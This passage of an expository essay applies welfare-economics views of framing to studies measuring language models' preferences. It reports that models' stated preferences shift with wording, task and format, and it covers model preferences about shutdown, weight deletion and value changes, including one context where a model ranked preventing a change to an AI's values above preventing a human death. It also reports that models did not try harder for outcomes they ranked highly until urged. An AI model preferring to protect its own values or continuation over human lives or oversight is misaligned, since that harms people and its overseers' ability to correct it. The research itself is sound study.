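The first gap is the problem that Broome's Maurice raised, and Broome openly fills it with a judgement about which differences make an outcome better. How damaging the conclusion is depends on that judgement. If a health ministry treats the wording of a form as irrelevant to the value of a programme, it is making a claim about what matters, but one that few people would dispute. The claims that the shame of backing out of a climb is irrelevant, or that an hour of pleasure counts the same whenever it comes, are far more contentious.

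### Who decides which frame counts

The three views of welfare differ on whether and how to exclude frames. Bernheim lets the analyst exclude a frame only with evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Economists who try to recover a stable preference use a theory of how frames distort choice. Sugden leaves each choice to the person making it, so nobody has to decide which frames to exclude.

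Choice data can't settle who is right. Even if Bernheim, Goldin and Reck, and Sugden all knew Joe's complete extended choice function, which gives his choice c(A, f) from every menu A under every display f, they could still disagree about which of those choices show what is good for him.

Other evidence can narrow the disagreement. An economist can find out whether customers understood a tariff, whether they would choose differently once they understood it, and whether they accept that they made a mistake. If they accept this, even Sugden has grounds for helping them.

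There is no such evidence for people who understand both descriptions of the disease problem, know that the wording sways them and still switch programmes when it changes. Bernheim would leave the two programmes unranked, and an economist with a theory of mistakes would pick whichever one the theory favoured. Sugden's criterion is of little use to the ministry, because the ministry must fund one programme for everyone and no patient gets to choose. It would have to decide on grounds other than its citizens' choices.

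## Language models whose preferences shift with wording

Researchers have begun to measure language models' preferences by asking the models to choose, and their results disagree. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They concluded that the models' preferences were coherent, and more so in larger models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing, and unrelated text in front of the question. In the same year Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck gave models trade-offs about matters such as shutdown or the loss of computing power. They found coherent preferences in 10.4% of the combinations of model and trade-off, and none at all in 54.2%, as Hung (2026) reports in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*.

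Hung points out that the two teams used different models, outcomes and types of question, so it is unclear which difference matters. Several experiments in 2026 varied the wording, the task the model is doing when it chooses, or the kind of question, one at a time. If preferences shift in any of these experiments, the causes could be the same as in people. The model may treat one option as two for no good reason, it may draw a sensible inference from the prompt, or the option itself may have changed.

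### From choices to utilities

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Researchers therefore ask each question many times. Many of them then fit a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome i has an average utility μᵢ, and that the utility behind any single choice varies around this average with a spread of σᵢ. The probability of choosing i over j is then

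Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50%, 0.5 into 69% and 1 into 84%. A computer finds the values of μ and σ that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the square root is always 1, and a model picks "100 dogs saved" over "you receive $100" 84% of the time and "you receive $10,000" over "you receive $100" 69% of the time. The utility of saving the dogs is then 1 higher than that of the $100, and the utility of the $10,000 is 0.5 higher, so the model should pick the dogs over the $10,000 about 69% of the time. If it does, a single set of utilities describes all three choices. If it mostly picks the $10,000, no single set fits them well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ran this kind of check on seven models. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used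 in the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives are worth one Japanese life. This requires deciding which outcome has a utility of zero, because choices determine only the gaps between utilities. Trhlik and colleagues assign zero to "no change". Suppose saving a life has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, so the exchange rate is 2. If another prompt leaves the life at 3 but lowers the money to 0.6, the exchange rate rises to 5, although the outcomes stay in the same order. Exchange rates are therefore much more sensitive to wording than rankings are, especially when one outcome is barely better than no change, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies small differences.

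An option's position also affects choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. In one test the two portfolios were identical, so an unbiased model would favour neither label. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

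A bias towards one position does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could tip a close choice between different ones. Buchanan and Foster removed it by asking every question again with the positions swapped. Suppose a model's preference for one portfolio over another measures +3 when that portfolio comes first and −1 when it comes second. The average, (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, is the preference, and the remaining 2 is a bonus for position, much like the bonus that Salant and Rubinstein's employee gives to the default pension. After this correction, every model preferred portfolios with a higher return and lower risk, and circular preferences were rare. The strength of the models' preferences was less stable than their order, since adding a third, clearly worse portfolio still changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two.

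### Changing the wording

The closest counterpart to the disease problem is in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026). They wrote 240 scenarios in which a user asks for advice about health, money, education or a legal dispute. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

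The models' answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, though they switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 1,301 cases, the model was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and said no when it gave the chance of failure. In another 681, it went from yes with the success wording to uncertain with the failure wording. These two shifts towards caution make up 92% of the changes, so random variation can't explain them. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the questions with three of the models, answers differed 7.1% of the time between runs with the same wording and 34.3% of the time between runs with different wordings.

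The two wordings give complementary probabilities of the same event, and two annotators checked every scenario, so the options are the same. It is harder to rule out that the model infers something about the user from the wording. The user doesn't say how much they stand to win or how badly they would take a loss. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and a good adviser could reasonably give that some weight. This would be information leakage with the model as the listener. Zhang and colleagues accept that varying the advice may sometimes be justified when a prompt leaves out what the user cares about.

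They also tried two remedies. One replaced both wordings with a single sentence giving the chances of both success and failure, and the rate of change fell to 6.7%. Because this makes the two prompts identical, it would have worked equally well whether the original shift was an error or a sensible inference from the wording. It does show that Kahneman and Tversky's advice to convert every description into a standard form, which people find hard to follow, is easy to apply to a model by rewriting its prompts.

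For the other remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept both wordings but told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the phrasing was positive or negative. The rate of change fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. A model that changed its answers only to allow for the user's worries could have stopped when told to, so the remaining shift, about three times the noise level, looks like a failure of invariance.

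A much larger shift appears in Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models a voting problem in which people choose A or B, and those who choose B die if too few others do the same. With one wording, which emphasises the chooser's own survival, the models chose B in 4.3% of runs. With another, which emphasises what the majority does, they chose B in 68.8%. Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but the wordings don't state the same things:

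| Situation | Own-survival wording | Majority wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, most choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B, most choose B | Not stated | You survive |
| Exact tie | You survive if you chose A; otherwise not stated | Not stated |

Most readers would fill the gaps as Wang and Zhang do. But the own-survival wording mentions only the good result of choosing A and only the bad result of choosing B. In DeKay's experiment on people, lopsided descriptions like this produced a shift twice the usual size.

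The wording may also change how a voter should expect others to vote. If all the voters read that everyone survives when most choose B, more of them will probably choose B, which makes B safer. A model that takes this into account is responding to the situation, although A is never the more dangerous choice for the voter. The 64.5-point gap could therefore come from an error, an inference about the other voters or a difference in what the prompts offer. Testing 82 models doesn't help to separate these explanations, because every model saw the same pair of prompts. The effect did vary between models. Mistral's went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%.

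Testing models on questions with known answers avoids disputes about which responses are reasonable. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine models on cases from law, medicine and finance. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain and asks how to file the claim. The correct category is "courts". Kim and colleagues asked whether this was a courts question and whether it was not, then repeated both questions with wrong categories. On the multiple-choice version, models scored 70–90% when the question included the right answer, 48–62% when it included a wrong one, and 55–62% when it included neither.

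No model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly, but this is a strict standard. Each case had at least 54 versions, so a model that independently got each one right 95% of the time would get them all right in at most about 6% of cases. The models averaged 52–61% on these questions, not far above guessing, so they often got the question wrong regardless of its wording. Many versions also added a premise, such as the customer's annoyance that the shop had closed, so they differed in more than wording.

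The multiple-choice versions that changed only the wording are a fairer test. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent model, answered 63% of these versions correctly and got every version right in 46% of cases. For the small Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 44% and 5%. The facts of the case determine the answer, so a difference in values doesn't justify these mistakes. A user who asks whether something is a consumer question may believe that it is, but that belief is weak evidence compared with the facts.

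### Changing the task

People seldom ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. They ask it to write something, and the model makes choices along the way. Trhlik and colleagues therefore gave five models the same pairs of options in five deployment contexts: a plain question, a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. The models could reason in writing before choosing, and made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

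One set of questions compared 15 countries, for instance on which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared the contexts two at a time and found that the choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons. With Llama 3.3 70B, one of the most sensitive models, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's output in 5%. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were stable, but they had tested changes like paraphrasing, so both findings can be right.

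The country questions also help explain why the answers shift. A model might reasonably give different answers about which people are cooler in a Reddit post and a school essay. But life expectancy doesn't depend on what the model is writing, so if two answers about it conflict, at least one must be wrong. The differences were significant in 40% of comparisons on matters of taste and 31% on matters of fact, so some of the shift is error.

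The other set of questions covered 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven regions of the world, sums of money, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. In each context, Trhlik and colleagues asked about every pair of outcomes ten times in each order and fitted a separate set of utilities. The broad order stayed the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two contexts, where 1 means an identical order.

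The exchange rates varied with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The figure was 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. The amount of money equivalent to a human life nearly doubled between contexts. Some changes reversed a ranking. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

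It isn't obvious whether the task is a frame or part of the option. A death averted in Africa is the same event whether a journalist or a blogger writes about it, so the task looks like a frame on Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test. But the model's choice determines only what a text will say, not who lives or dies, and a news article that favours one outcome is a different option from a Reddit post that favours it. On this view, the model is like the matchmaker who chooses different husbands for different women.

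The model may also be guessing what the user wants from a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate a changed preference from a changed guess about the user's expectations. But they show that the plain question isn't a privileged measure of the model's preferences. Its results differed from the rest more than those of any other context except the Reddit post, and models answered it in a distinct formal, hedged style.

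### Changing the kind of question

The format of a question can change a model's answer even when the task and the options stay the same. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge what a described user would want. In one format, the models estimated the most the user would pay for an item. In another, they were given two items with prices and estimated how much one price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

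A model's estimates of what a user would pay for each of two options imply how it should compare them. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $360, and up to $300 for a flight that costs $220. The user would gain $40 from the first flight and $80 from the second. So if the model compares them directly, it should answer that the cheaper flight could cost $40 more before the user stopped preferring it.

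Ford and colleagues ran each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two formats gave results that differed by more than chance would explain in 42–88% of 48 comparisons. In one to six of the 48, the model's preferred offer changed with the format. An agent that buys things for people could therefore make a different purchase if its designer chose the other format. Typical errors were about 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotel rooms.

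Some of this inconsistency may be a reasonable response to the prompt. The question about a single item gives no price, while the question about two items gives both prices, and a high price can suggest a better room. The hotel experiment offered the same three kinds of room at three different prices, so a model that treated price as a sign of quality would have given the most contradictory answers there. The prices could equally have acted as anchors. The arithmetic also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent, which is false for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they note that people also contradict themselves in such tasks.

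Hung studied a wider range of formats, this time on what models prefer for themselves. Eight models judged 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung used five formats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model gives up points to avoid an outcome, with its severity in numbers
- the same kind of game, with its severity in words
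- a direct request for an exchange rate
- a request that the model predict its own choice

Hung ran every combination five times, giving 11,400 answers. After putting the scores on a common scale, Hung split their variation according to its source. The analysis needs complete data, and only five models had it:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between outcomes, the same for every model and format | 17.9% |
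| Differences between outcomes that change with the format, the same for every model | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold in every format | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the format | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 31.1% |

Only the rows about models show how models' preferences differ from one another. The part that changes with the format makes up 87.6% of these differences. Simulated data with no format effect gave 28% on average because of noise, so the result is far above what chance would produce. The estimate stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out single formats, single models or the four outcomes that suited the games least.

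The 87.6% figure leaves out the 17.9% that all the models and formats have in common, so it isn't the share of a model's answers that format accounts for. The common part may resemble the broad order that Trhlik and colleagues found. Hung also found no reliable difference between models in their attitudes to the deletion of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This could mean that the format determines the answers, or that the models all have the same attitude.

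The sample is also small. Hung had to drop Llama, Hermes and Claude. Claude refused 18% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every scored request for an exchange rate. The experiment didn't vary the deployment context or the wording within each format, so it can't show how they compare with format as sources of instability.

The formats may also offer different choices, since giving up points to avoid shutdown is a different decision from choosing between shutdown and some other outcome. The forced choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' predictions of them, and the two games had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. But the forced choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with the game that used numbers and −0.29 with the game that used words. Hung can't rule out that a scoring mistake caused the negative correlation. If it didn't, the games and the forced choices may measure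 different attitudes, in which case neither has to be wrong.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

Repeated sampling is the most basic control, since without it a researcher can't tell a framing effect from random variation. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 7.1% with 34.3% is a good example. Exchange rates need the same control, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if they differ only by chance. The best comparison for the figure of 2.47 would therefore be the same calculation on five repeats of one context.

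Researchers also have to swap the order of the options, because a bias towards the first label can look like a preference. Trhlik and colleagues did this, as did Buchanan and Foster. Researchers also need to check that the prompts are equivalent by listing every possible result and seeing whether each prompt states it. Such a list would have exposed the gaps in Wang and Zhang's voting problem before the experiment began.

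The remaining control is to show the model both versions of a prompt, ask whether they describe the same choice, and let it revise its answers. Zhang and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Kim and colleagues, Ford and colleagues and Hung sent each prompt separately, so no model saw two versions together. A model that agrees the versions match but still answers them differently violates invariance in Kahneman and Tversky's sense, which relies on the chooser's own judgement. If the model says they don't match, the researcher can ask what the difference is and check the answer against the text. Telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording would then show how much of the shift depends on what the model infers about the user from the wording.

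One weakness of this control is that a model's explanation of its answers may not describe what produced them. In one respect, language models are easier to study than people. A person who has read about lives saved remembers it when reading about deaths, but a model in a new session does not, so researchers can observe the same model under every frame and record its whole extended choice function. Goldin and Reck needed assumptions about groups of people to estimate how many would choose consistently, whereas a researcher studying a model can count its consistent choices directly.

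### What the welfare approaches would keep

The approaches to welfare can also be applied to a model's measured preferences, whether these matter for the model's own sake or because it acts for someone else. Bernheim and Rangel's P* ranks one option above another only if the chooser never takes the lower-ranked one. Models choose partly at random, so "never" has to become something like "in fewer than half the runs, in every context". P* would then keep most of the broad order that Trhlik and colleagues found, such as saving a life above receiving money, but it would keep exchange rates only as ranges. In at least six of the seven regions, it would give Claude Sonnet 4.6 no ranking between preventing a change to an AI's values and preventing a death.

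An analyst could get more rankings by leaving contexts out of the welfare-relevant domain, but Bernheim would ask for evidence that the model misunderstood those contexts. Kim and colleagues' results would justify ignoring a small model's answers to questions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" No comparable evidence justifies ignoring the Reddit posts. There is also no reason to keep only the plain question, because Trhlik and colleagues found that it is one more context, and an unusual one.

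Goldin and Reck's method can be applied to the voting problem by treating each run as a member of a population and leaving out the runs without a valid answer. B then gets 4.5% of the choices with the own-survival wording and 76.5% with the majority wording. If the change in wording moves choices in only one direction, 4.5% of the population would choose B under both wordings and 23.5% would choose A under both. These consistent choosers are 28% of the total, and 16% of them prefer B. For the whole population, the share that prefers B could be anywhere from 4.5% to 76.5%. This range assumes that the two wordings offer the same choice and don't change what anyone prefers, which the gaps in the prompts make doubtful.

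Sugden's approach doesn't require measuring preferences. Anthropic has given its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations. In Hung's experiment, answers about leaving a distressing conversation didn't reliably distinguish between models. That unreliability wouldn't matter on Sugden's individual criterion, since the ability to leave adds an option and removes none. But Sugden wrote about citizens, and the argument works only if a model's opportunities matter. The criterion also gives no guidance on whether to delete a model's weights, because the developer makes that choice.

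### Measuring the welfare of AI systems

Researchers who try to measure AI welfare are cautious about their results. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, assume that satisfying a being's preferences correlates with its welfare, and leave open whether models have any welfare. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some sessions the room with the favourite topics cost the most coins to enter, and in others the room with criticism paid the most.

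In Tagliabue and Dung's experiments, models' stated preferences often agreed with their behaviour, though more in some models and conditions than in others. But wording affected the answers to even the opening question. They asked Claude Opus 4 what it would most like to talk about or work on, 100 times ending with "if you could select anything" and 100 times with "if given complete freedom". The three most common themes were the same for both endings. With the first ending, consciousness came up 74 times and understanding 66. With the second, understanding came up 84 times and consciousness 49. The answers support ranking these themes above the rest, but not ranking them against each other.

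In another experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a wellbeing questionnaire with 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Changes that should make no difference, such as telling the model to put a flower emoji after every word, generally altered the answers. Tagliabue and Dung say they are "currently uncertain" whether their methods measure welfare. They argue that agreement between independent measures is better evidence than disagreement, because a model may have preferences it cannot report. Hung's forced choices and self-predictions agreed almost perfectly, but they are nearly the same question, so they are hardly independent measures.

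Zhou and Ackerman question whether the measured utilities are preferences in the ordinary sense. They told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. A model's choices can therefore fit a utility function closely even if the outcomes don't lead it to make more effort. Tagliabue and Dung accept that their results are weak evidence of preferences for anyone with a more demanding view of what a preference is.

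Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for similar shifts and published the results in April 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its behaviour and safety. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They add that the test covered one family of models and a narrow set of questions about welfare.

Changing the wording may also change who is choosing. Hung reports that Robert Long and colleagues, who argued in 2026 for studying AI welfare by experiment, distinguish the model (the trained system), the instance (one running copy of it) and the persona (the character it takes on). If a request for a video script brings out one persona and a plain question brings out another, their conflicting choices may be no more incoherent than two people voting differently. An analyst could then keep only what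 all the personas agree on, as some economists do with a person's several selves, but would still have to decide which personas count.

These shifts matter because Anthropic has promised to ask every model about its preferences before retiring it, and to publish the answers. Hung recommends reporting the format with any such answer, and repeating the questions in other formats before acting on it. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of one model's preferences would take about 38 formats, and researchers have so far built four families of them.
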